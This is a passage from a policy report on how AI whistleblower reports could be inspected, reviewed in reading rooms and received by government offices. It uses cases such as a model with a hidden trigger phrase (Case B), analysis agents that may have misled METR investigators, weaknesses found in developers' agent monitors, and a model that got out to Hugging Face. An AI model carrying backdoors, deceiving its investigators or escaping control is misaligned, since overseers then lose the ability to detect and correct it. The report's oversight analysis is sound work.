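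### Where an inspection can fail

Inspectors may lack the skill to understand what they see. METR's staff are specialists, but they still had too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. A government inspector would face the same volume of data, probably with less experience.

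However, outsiders can do useful technical work. METR reports that its staff spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. It also reports finding new vulnerabilities at OpenAI, where its staff and a Redwood employee spent a similar period. Governments can hire or borrow such people. Article 92 allows for outside experts, and the draft American law would let the federal centre pay above normal government rates. Few such experts are available, which is a reason to save inspections for serious reports and to use pointers to decide where inspectors start.

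A company can also stage what an inspector sees, as Theranos did in 2013. Random tests like METR's and direct searches of the company's systems help, but the best safeguard is an employee who knows what is missing and feels safe mentioning it. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Conditions at OpenAI in October suggest how much that privacy matters. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Mikita Balesni, one of three researchers the company had just dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it dismissed the researchers over contact with evaluators.

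Letting staff speak privately with an evaluator conflicts with one of the protections against leaks. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work. An escort can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but few people will report a manager's misconduct with an escort present. The company could instead log every file the evaluator opens, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, and let the evaluator interview staff alone.

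Letting inspectors in carries a risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Inspection keeps this risk low for model weights, because an inspector can test them without copying them. The risk is higher for training methods, which the inspector may remember. Reuters reports that one proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, but they could still move to another company later.

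## Reading rooms and read-in procedures

A reading room is a place where reviewers may examine material but may not copy it or take it away. A read-in is the procedure for giving a named person access to restricted material after vetting and briefing them. Inspectors and embedded evaluators need some version of both, because otherwise a company has only their word that they copied nothing.

Both arrangements separate permission to see material from permission to keep it. In Case A, an official who sees the run log can learn that the true score was higher than the published one. If the official could also keep the log, they could email it to a colleague or lose it, along with the model's answers about weapons. If seeing the evidence is enough, outsiders can examine it without anyone moving it, and the access premise fails.

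### Admitting a reviewer

Two existing sets of rules cover most of the procedure. The European Parliament's *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents* (2015) governed access to draft texts of a trade deal. The Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* is a model order from the federal court that covers Silicon Valley, and it governs what each side in a patent suit may see of the other's secrets. An AI regulator could combine them as follows:

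1. The official in charge decides who needs to see the material and how much of it. Case A may need one biologist and one investigator.
2. The official vets those people for conflicts of interest. The Northern District of California asks for an expert's résumé, current employer and everyone who has paid them for work in their field in the past five years.
3. Each reviewer signs an undertaking. Readers at the European Parliament acknowledged that they must not remove, photograph or copy a document, or disclose it without authority.
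4. Someone briefs the reviewer on the rules. The Parliament required this once, and members could do it by reading and signing a document.
5. The reviewer works under supervision. At the Parliament, readers left their phones in a locker and a staff member stayed with them throughout.
6. Staff control the notes. Readers could write by hand on special watermarked paper and take those pages home.
7. Before the reviewer leaves, staff check that every document has come back complete.
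8. Staff keep a log of who came in and when they left.

The read-in ends with the briefing, and the rules of the room apply from then on. A reviewer can still break them, so the undertaking needs to carry a penalty. In a lawsuit, the judge can punish a breach, but a regulator would need a law or a contract that provides for punishment.

### Source code in patent suits

A company in a software patent suit often has to show its source code to lawyers and experts working for a competitor. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains in a guide for judges that court orders in such cases must keep sensitive information from the other company's decision-makers as well as from the public. The Californian model order has three tiers of secrecy, one of them only for source code.

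Under the order's optional section on source code, the company puts the code on a secured computer with no internet or network connection, in a secured room at its lawyers' office or another place both sides accept. Reviewers can search the code but cannot copy any of it onto a device. The company may watch them, but only to make sure they don't record, copy or transmit the code. Reviewers can ask for paper copies of limited portions to use in court papers or testimony, but not just because they prefer to read on paper.

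The order makes it easier to inspect the code than to get copies of it. A company that objects to an expert has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need, but if it objects to a request for paper copies, the side that wants them has to justify the request. The judge in *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc.* (2013) declined to change that printing rule and refused to let reviewers make electronic copies. The judge also approved Apple's plan for reviewers to work and take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. Apple banned mobile phones from the room and promised a landline.

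These rules would suit the evidence in Case A, which is text that an expert can read and understand. But in a patent suit both sides have lawyers, and a judge settles their disputes within weeks or months. A law that created reading rooms for AI safety would have to specify who settles disputes, because otherwise the company would decide them itself by refusing.

### The search of OpenAI's training data

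The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on their articles without permission. To find out which articles OpenAI had used, the newspapers needed to search the training data, which OpenAI said was several hundred terabytes. That was too much to hand over, so the two sides agreed on an inspection. The judge approved its terms in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024).

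The newspapers had to name each reviewer at least five business days ahead. Reviewers signed a non-disclosure agreement, showed photo identification and signed a log every day. They worked in a secure room on a laptop connected to a computer that held the data, and could not bring in phones, cameras or drives. They took notes on a separate computer. The notes could not include the training data, but could record which files it contained and statistics such as the number of matches. OpenAI could watch for copying, but only from outside the room. It also had to provide a nearby room with internet access where nobody monitored the reviewers.

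The two sides soon disagreed about how well this worked. In their joint letter to the judge on 1 November 2024, The New York Times and Daily News said that the first week had been disrupted nearly a dozen times, and that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches that were still running. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of their works, but didn't know how many remained. They asked the judge to make OpenAI identify the works itself. OpenAI replied in its half of the letter that the newspapers' consultants had caused the trouble by overwhelming the system with badly formed searches. It said it had built them a powerful machine and installed hundreds of tools, and that some of the programs they requested did not exist.

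Two weeks later the newspapers lost some of their work. OpenAI had given them two virtual machines (computers simulated in software). In a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the newspapers' lawyers said that on 14 November OpenAI engineers erased all the programs and search results stored on one of them. The lawyers said they had no reason to think it was deliberate. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)* reports that OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the original folders and file names, so the newspapers could not use the recovered data to show where their articles had gone into the models. Karpan (2024) reported in *NYT To OpenAI* that the newspapers said they had lost a week's worth of results.

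OpenAI denied destroying evidence. It said the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that this change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. It saw no reason to think any files were lost. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) summarised the question for the judge as whether OpenAI had deleted evidence or only reformatted a drive, after which the newspapers could run their searches again.

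On either account, the reviewers' work was on a machine that the other side ran. The reviewers had no complete copy of their own, and the protocol didn't require anyone to make one. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* of March 2025, which came after the loss and set nearly the same terms for data held by Microsoft, didn't require backups of reviewers' work either. An inexpensive remedy would be for reviewers to save their work every night to an encrypted drive in a safe inside the room, to which only they had the key, and for the company to promise not to alter their machines without written consent. The backup would add little risk of a leak because the drive would never leave the room.

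### What members of parliament could learn in two hours

The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) was a proposed trade deal between the European Union and the United States. The most sensitive texts, called consolidated texts, put both sides' proposals into a single document. According to European Sources Online's *TTIP*, only officials with a need to know and a limited number of members of the European Parliament could read them at first. The Parliament's reading room banned note-taking when it opened. The Parliament lifted the ban that September, but GUE/NGL, a left-wing group in the Parliament, protested outside the room that too few members could enter.

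A deal in December 2015 opened the consolidated TTIP texts to all members of the European Parliament and of national parliaments. IISD's *European Commission gives in to pressures for increased transparency of TTIP texts* reports that the EU's trade commissioner announced reading rooms for all 28 capitals. Members of national parliaments could bring in only a pencil for their notes, according to *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States* (2016), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The Berlin room opened twice a day for two hours. Correctiv's *35 square meters of transparency* (2016) reported that members there read from a screen with no internet connection and could take notes but not copy out quotations.

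Katja Kipping, a member of the German parliament, complained that she had two hours to read some 300 pages, or 24 seconds a page, according to The Independent's *TTIP*. In War on Want's *What I didn’t read in the TTIP reading room*, she wrote that members could not bring specialists with them, even ones with a security clearance. Trade texts depend on definitions and exceptions that few politicians can interpret without help. An official alone with the run log in Case A would have the same trouble deciding whether the grading software had made a mistake. The need-to-know decision should therefore cover a team with the necessary skills, who should have the room for as long as the work takes.

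Confidentiality rules also stopped members from publicly discussing what they had read. This is a serious limit on politicians, but they could at least vote on the text after reading it. A safety reviewer who could tell nobody would be useless, so an undertaking for AI reviewers should state what they may report and to whom. It could let them tell the agency everything relevant, and tell the reporter whether the records supported the concern.

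In May 2016 Greenpeace published 248 pages of the secret negotiating texts. The leak is weak evidence about how secure the reading rooms were, because Greenpeace did not name its source, and negotiators and officials also had access to the texts.

### Running experiments on a model

A person can understand a trade text by reading it, but model weights are a very long list of numbers. Reading a trillion of them at one per second would take almost 32,000 years and reveal practically nothing about the model. The reviewer in Case B has to run the model, so the room has to be a laboratory for supervised experiments.

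The reviewer sends pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the suspected trigger phrase, and counts the unsafe answers. If the phrase causes an unsafe answer every time, a dozen pairs will show it. If it does so only once in 100 prompts, the chance of missing it in *n* prompts is 0.99ⁿ, so the reviewer needs about 300 prompts with the phrase to bring that chance below 5%. If it does so once in 1,000, the reviewer needs about 3,000.

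The computing time for this is cheap. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, 3,000 answers of about 750 words each would cost at most $15. A much larger model might cost a hundred times as much to run, or at most $1,500. Further experiments would cost more. If the engineer remembered the phrase slightly wrong, the reviewer may have to try thousands of variations. The reviewer may also want to compare the model's internal activity with and without the phrase, or to retrain a copy to see whether hidden behaviour emerges, which could occupy many processors for days.

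The reviewer needs tools that ordinary customers do not have, including a program that sends prompts in bulk and saves every answer. They also need control over the standing instructions that the company places before each conversation and the setting that determines how much the answers vary. They must be able to turn off any separate filter that blocks unsafe answers, because a filter could hide the behaviour without removing it from the model.

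A team of two or three could do the work. One person would design the tests and judge the answers. Another would check that the machine was running the right version of the model, using a hash if the company had deposited one, and that nothing was altering the prompts before they reached the model. The company could supply a technician to keep the hardware running, but the reviewers should not depend on it for pay or future contracts.

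The people responsible for the model must not see the queries during the tests. If they learned the phrase, they could add a filter for it the same day, and perhaps guess which engineer had known about it. A room like the one in the New York Times case would not prevent this, because the reviewers' laptop was connected to a computer that OpenAI ran. For Case B, the company should load a copy of the model onto machines that have no link to the rest of its network, and the reviewers should hold the only log of what they typed. A frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so the "room" may include a locked section of the company's data centre.

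Some processors can encrypt the data they are working on, so that even the machine's owner can't easily read it. This could hide the queries without a separate set of machines. However, researchers have broken such protections by physically tampering with the hardware, which a company could also do in its own data centre.

The company's guards can still control what leaves. The rule in the New York Times case, which let reviewers record statistics but not the data, works well here. A reviewer might take out a sheet recording unsafe answers to 212 of 3,000 prompts with the phrase and 4 of 3,000 without it. These figures would support the engineer's concern and would not help anyone build a weapon. A reviewer who could remove the answers themselves might take out hazardous instructions, or enough text for a competitor to train an imitation of the model cheaply.

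### What a reviewer can remember

A reading room protects short secrets less well than long ones, since exit checks can't stop reviewers from remembering what they read. This hardly matters for weights, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers. But a training method can be short enough to remember, and a reviewer who understands the one in Case C will leave knowing it.

Patent courts face the same problem when an expert reads a competitor's designs. The Northern District of California's model order includes an optional clause that bars anyone who sees the most sensitive technical material from helping to write patent claims on the same subject until two years after the case ends. The order also defines an expert as someone who has never worked, and is not expected to work, for either party or a competitor.

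An AI version of the bar could stop the reviewer in Case C from developing training methods for anyone for two years. Many methods, though not all, would lose their value in that time. But many of the people who can judge a frontier training method have worked for a frontier developer, so the Californian definition would exclude them, and the rest may not want to give up two years of research for one review. The agency would probably have to pay reviewers during the bar and accept former employees of other developers who no longer held shares in those companies.

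It is better if the reviewer never learns the method. To test the researcher's claim that the method is powerful and takes little computing power to apply, the reviewer could bring an ordinary model that anyone can download and measure how many practice break-ins it completes. The company would then apply its method to that model inside the room, using a program that the reviewer can start but not read. The reviewer would measure the model again and record how many processors the program used and for how long. If the model improved sharply after a few days on modest hardware, the reviewer would have confirmed most of the claim. The company would have to delete the altered model afterwards, because it would be dangerous too.

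This test has two gaps. The company could supply a weakened version of its method, though the reviewer could compare its results with the earlier ones the researcher pointed to. The reviewer also can't tell from the program's running time what it cost to prepare the data. A second reviewer could check purchase records and staff hours for that, so that neither reviewer would hold the whole secret.

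### What the company can learn from its visitors

Reading rooms are best at controlling copying, but the company usually runs the room and can see what the reviewers are looking for. Under the 2024 protocol in the New York Times case, a reviewer who wanted a printout had to save the passage in a special folder with its file name, location and line numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to supply the printout or object. This endangered nobody, because the newspapers had already said publicly what they were looking for. In Case A, however, a request for the message thread would point to the evaluator, just as a precise preservation notice would.

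The reviewer's notes could be just as revealing. Under the same Southern District of New York protocol, reviewers could not encrypt their notes, and copied them onto their own drive each evening under OpenAI's supervision. In Case A those notes might contain the evaluator's name. A company can also guess the subject of a visit from the choice of reviewer, for example if it hears that a specialist in biological weapons is coming. One alternative in the Northern District of California's model order lets a party keep its expert's name secret if the expert neither works for a competitor nor expects to. An agency could also send reviewers from a standing panel with mixed skills, so that their names would reveal little about the visit.

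To hide which thread the reviewer wants, the agency can require the company to load a large set of records into the room, such as every release discussion from the past year. The reviewer then searches them on a machine whose log the company cannot read, and asks for no printout. A neutral person, appointed by the agency or a court, checks the reviewer's notes for sensitive material. If the agency later needs the thread as proof, it can demand that thread along with many others. Loading so many records takes the company time and shows the reviewers far more of its business than the concern requires, but the material stays in the building, and reading a few extra pages there does much less harm than copying them would.

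With these changes, a reading room would serve the reporters in Cases A and B well, but the one in Case C less well, because readers might still remember what they saw. In Case D, both the developer and the government agency that bought the model are parties to the conduct, so the employee needs a host independent of both, and neither should choose the reviewers.

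## Government offices as recipients

An employee who wants an inspection and an expert who leaves a reading room both need an official to report to. A cleared recipient is an official whom the government has vetted and authorised to receive restricted material. If a reporter can reach one, the access premise is much weaker, because the official can use legal powers to get evidence that the reporter would otherwise have to copy.

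### Authority, clearance and skill

A government official may need three things to handle a report: legal authority to receive it, a security clearance if the material is classified, and enough technical skill to understand it. Calling an official "cleared" doesn't establish all three, because having one doesn't imply having the others.

An official's authority to take a report comes from a law that also protects the person who makes it. Without such a law, the employer can treat the conversation as a breach of contract. A security clearance follows a background check and, in the United States, lets a person see classified information up to a certain level if their job requires it. Model weights and training methods usually belong to private companies and aren't classified, so an official can read about them without a clearance. A clearance still means somebody has checked the official's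 finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, but it doesn't stop the official from later joining a rival developer.

An employee can talk to any member of Congress, but few members could tell from a run log whether the grading software had made a mistake. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States, may have both the clearance and the skill to do so. But a law that protects reports only to regulators, law enforcement and Congress might not cover talking to that analyst. Outside evaluators have the skill, but Rep. Josh Gottheimer argued in November 2026 that they lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. That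 would give cleared experts access to the evidence, but employees would still need legal protection to speak to them.

One person rarely has all three qualifications, so an office can divide them among its staff. An intake officer with the legal authority takes the report, then consults a cleared expert on the technical questions. The officer must be legally allowed to share the report with the expert, and the reporter should know in advance who else will see it.

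### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would bar employers from punishing current or former employees and contractors for giving information to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor, or to someone else in the company who can deal with the problem, but it does not list journalists or campaign groups as recipients.

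The reporter must reasonably believe that the information concerns a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Federal law protecting government employees has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. The evaluator in Case A would do well on this test if the company were about to release a model that gives strong help with biological weapons. The researcher in Case C would have a harder time meeting it, because the harm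 depends on someone outside the company obtaining or rediscovering the training method.

The bill protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger, which is narrower than protecting reports of the danger itself. If an engineer finds a hidden behaviour and tells the government the same day, the company can argue that it hadn't yet had a chance to respond. Telling a manager first would be safer for the engineer, but it would warn the company.

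The definition of a security lapse is also narrow. It covers an employee who knows that the weights are badly guarded. It does not clearly cover one who knew of the vulnerability through which OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face, because that flaw let the model out rather than exposing it to theft. That employee would have to rely on the danger test.

The bill also protects reporters only for a "lawful act". Describing a danger and giving a run number is probably lawful, but copying the weights may be a crime. Trade secrets are harder, because the existing immunity for giving them to officials requires a suspected violation of law. A company could argue that an employee who revealed a secret to explain a *lawful* danger had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection too. The researcher in Case C is in this position. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity, as Wilson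 and colleagues propose.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI consider the bill's limits a sensible guard against the theft of secrets. They accept that the bill probably doesn't cover fears about highly speculative future harms.

Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. Contracts could not waive these rights. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) points out that the bill offers no rewards; Beri and Baker, however, found that programmes with rewards did better.

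The bill may leave out evaluators who work inside a developer without pay, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person. AIWI proposes covering everyone with access to a system under a written agreement. It also proposes fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, because the bill only requires companies to compensate the people they wronged.

The bill creates no office to receive reports and sets no rules for handling them. An employee could lawfully give a sensitive document to a congressional aide, who might keep it on an ordinary laptop. Other laws offer some protection. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year, but the Act does not require agencies to store those secrets securely.

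### Where the American proposals stand

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its health, education and labour committee. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

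Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also put nearly identical protections into amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They also praised the amendment for covering contractors, as S. 1792 does. At the start of December the amendment was not law, because Congress had not settled the final bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes negotiations dominated by limits on selling AI chips to China.

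The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, had its own ban on retaliation in section 113, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Employers could not have used contracts or arbitration clauses to take these rights away, and employees who won could have claimed double back pay, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. But the ban covered only reports of violations of federal law, so it would have given the reporters in Cases B and C little protection.

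The two representatives then broke the draft into separate bills. The frontier safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists no section on whistleblowers. Lau and colleagues report that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

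The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes rules for handling sensitive information that S. 1792 lacks. It would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set up a secure way to submit such information and a process for protecting trade secrets. It would also exempt reports from licensed verifiers, the private bodies that assess the largest developers, from public-records requests. Congress could extend both provisions to employees' reports. If only one of the bills passed, employees would lack either a secure office to report to or protection for using it.

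### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so it covers the evaluator in Case A but may not cover the engineer in Case B.

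Such an employee may report a breach of SB 53 itself, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack on a hospital that might kill 20 patients would fall below this threshold, but an employee who foresaw it could still meet the federal bill's danger test.

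The evaluator in Case A doesn't have to argue about the number of deaths, because SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An older California law covers employees in any job. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, explain that it protects reports of any legal violation, whether made to a government agency or within the company. The main gap in California is therefore a danger that breaks no law and either falls below the catastrophic threshold or is noticed by someone whose job SB 53 doesn't cover.

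Every quarter, large developers must show the reports from their anonymous internal channel, and the company's responses, to senior officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This helps if the manager in Case A acted alone, but less if the whole leadership approved the lower score, because the channel doesn't reach anyone outside the company.

SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law but does not create a specialist office to receive them. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports received, which may give the first official count of how often AI employees use a law like this.

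| Law or bill | Who may receive a report | What it may concern | How officials must handle it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, supervisors | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers, lapses that could allow theft | No special rules | Pending in the Senate |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors | Breaches of SB 53, dangers arising from catastrophic risks | Exempt from public-records requests | In force |
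| EU whistleblower law, with the AI Office's tool | The AI Office, national authorities, the employer, and the public in limited cases | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU law that the Directive covers | Encryption, restricted access and a duty to conceal the reporter's identity | In force for AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 |

### Europe's anonymous inbox

The European Union's AI Office, which has no equivalent in the American laws and bills, opened a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among the people who can use it. They may write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous.

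Suppose the engineer in Case B works in Dublin. The engineer describes the hidden behaviour, gives the phrase that seems to trigger it, and names the model version. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, and within 14 it decides whether it has the authority to handle the case. Its staff can use a secure inbox to ask how often the phrase worked, and the engineer can answer anonymously. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the office reports back on what it has done.

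An unsigned letter would not allow such follow-up questions. The deadlines are less useful, because they limit how long the engineer waits for news but don't require the office to act. A company can release a model and sell it widely within three months.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has automatically covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, most employees who used the tool had little legal protection and relied on their identity staying secret. An engineer employed in San Francisco could also use the tool, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

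The European Commission invites people who use its reporting tool to attach supporting documents. Its page on the tool has no advice about leaving out weights or hazardous test results, and no figures on how many people have used it. Above the upload button, the Commission could ask people to describe where sensitive files are and wait for instructions. It could also limit file size, which would block weights.

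The Commission runs a separate tool for other complaints about AI providers, so its staff shouldn't have to pick out insiders' reports from thousands of messages from unhappy customers.

### One office for every report

In April 2025, Bullock and Arnold argued for a similar office in California, in comments on a draft of what became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They said that handling information properly may matter even more than protecting the people who provide it. They expected that without a plan, there would be no clear chain of command for processing a report, sharing it securely with decision-makers or acting on it.

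Bullock and Arnold proposed a secure, government-run hotline or office with set procedures for each of those steps. Companies would know that their secrets were going to people trained to guard them. People who report concerns would have more assurance that someone would use the information, which could justify the risk of reporting. The government would learn to respond faster, and Bullock and Arnold think that ability is worth building early because nobody knows which risks future systems will pose.

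A single office also makes the three qualifications easier to combine. A government can hire four technical experts to judge reports at one office, but would struggle to find four for each of ten agencies. With a single office, reporters also don't have to work out which agency has authority over a dangerous model.

LawAI's option of protecting only people who report to a designated office goes further than Bullock and Arnold's comments, which do not ask California to make the office the only lawful recipient. Most of the objections apply to the exclusive version. A country can have a specialist office without making it exclusive, as in Europe, where people can also report to national authorities and, under certain conditions, to the public.

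If the law allows only one recipient, anyone who wants to suppress a report needs to influence only one office. Companies can do this without bribery, because the office will depend on their cooperation and its staff may hope to work for them. Political pressure can also influence the office. Lau and colleagues describe a dispute at the Commerce Department, where the FRONTIER Act would place its AI Security office. According to the New York Times, Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, on suspicion of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the secretary's family had influenced his decisions. None of this proves that anyone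 blocked the case, but an employee with evidence against a well-connected company might hesitate if that department were the only place to take it.

Even an honest office can have too few staff to handle reports. The Great American AI Act would have put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in charge of frontier safety. CAISI's annual budget was then $15 million, and the draft would have authorised $100 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act*. However, Congress can authorise money without providing it. If an employee costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $15 million pays for 60 people, who would have to test models and oversee auditors as well as read reports.

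A government can close or defund an office that receives reports. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports federal inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government agencies. The websites of several inspectors general went offline, including their pages on how to report wrongdoing. Anyone whose only protected channel was one of those pages would have had to wait or report without protection.

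### When the government is part of the problem

In Case D, a government agency is a party to the conduct, and a designated office in the Commerce Department would belong to the same administration as that agency. The FRONTIER Act would also let federal officials restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the office could close the file in good faith if its lawyers decided that the agency's request was lawful.

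The NSA's staff are among the best qualified to judge the test results, but the agency would be an awkward alternative because it is part of the Defense Department, which may well be the customer.

When a report goes to a federal regulator, a useful second recipient has to answer to someone other than the president. A second federal regulator adds less protection because both may bury the report for the same reason. Suppose each regulator has a 20% chance of burying it. If their reasons are unrelated, such as a careless clerk at one and a backlog at the other, the chance that both bury it is only 4%. If both bury reports because the president wants silence, the chance stays close to 20%.

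A state attorney general is another possible recipient. Trahan's office says that sharing enforcement with the states would keep the federal government from becoming a "single point of failure". In Case D, California's attorney general could demand that the developer hand over the emails, and could fine it if removing the limits violated its published safety framework. But the developer might argue that its federal contract overrides state law, and a state has little power to make a federal agency explain its actions.

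Inspectors general have better access. They usually have investigators with clearances, report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency, and can order contractors to hand over documents. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the United States Code also protects the employee in Case D, but not the reporters in the other cases. It covers employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it lists inspectors general and members of Congress among the recipients. Contractors working for intelligence agencies come under separate rules.

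If the developer dismisses the employee, an inspector general investigates and the head of the agency decides whether to order a remedy. In Case D, the agency head could be the person who wanted the safety limits removed, but the employee can sue if the agency refuses a remedy or takes too long. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (H.R. 5578) would help in a related case, where the agency tells the developer to take the employee off the contract. The House took up the bill to protect contractors' staff "when a Federal employee orders a reprisal", according to the Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*. Newsroom America listed it for the House floor on 30 November.

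Inspectors general can lose their jobs too. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in one night in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice or reasons, but did not reinstate them. The defense secretary can also stop some investigations by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, but must then tell Congress why.

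The president has less control over Congress than over any other recipient. Any member can hear the employee, and a committee can compel the developer and the agency to produce records. Neither can fine the company or stop the model, though a public hearing may persuade someone who can. The majority party decides which records a committee demands, so Congress's usefulness to an employee depends heavily on elections. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and the government's ties to them. A year earlier, the president's own party ran the committees. More than two dozen House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to assess the causes of AI incidents but can't compel anyone to produce records.

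A 2019 complaint about President Trump shows how an inspector general and Congress can work together. An intelligence officer wrote that the president had pressed Ukraine's leader in a phone call to investigate a political rival. The officer had not heard the call and relied on colleagues' accounts. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, had 14 days to assess the complaint and found it credible and urgent. The law then gave Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, seven days to send it to Congress. Maguire withheld it on the Justice Department's advice.

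Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, without revealing what was in it. The committees demanded the complaint, and within three weeks the White House had released it and a record of the call. The officer had never needed a copy of that record. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

Lawmakers could make what Atkinson did routine. A designated AI office would give every report a number and send only that number and the date to a congressional committee on which both parties have a say. If the office had not recorded an outcome after 90 days, the senior member from either party could ask why. The committee would hold no secrets that could be stolen, and the company could not identify anyone from a number. The reporter would also keep the number and could give it to the committee if the office denied receiving the report.

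A description and pointers would do little harm in most offices, so the law can let employees send them to any official on a long list, including members of Congress and state attorneys general. Hazardous test results need an office with secure storage and staff who understand them, and few offices have both. The employee in Case D can start with anyone on the long list, because a handful of emails and a page of failed tests would not help anyone build a model.

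## Filter teams that screen what recipients may see

Employees may send an office more than it needs, by mistake or because nobody told them what to leave out. Even a secure office then has to decide which of its staff may read the material. A filter team, kept separate from the investigation, screens the material before investigators see it. The team can release an item, release a redacted version or withhold the item. This screening gives companies less reason to keep investigators out.

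A filter team screens a page after it arrives, whereas a reporter redacts it before it leaves the company and without knowing what the investigators already have. The team can therefore limit how far the material spreads but cannot undo the copying. Screening also differs from triage, which sorts reports by merit. Under the SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), staff usually forward complaints for closer review if they seem credible, probative and substantive. A filter team may hold back even the most damning page in a file because that page also explains how to make a weapon.

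### Protecting what clients tell their lawyers

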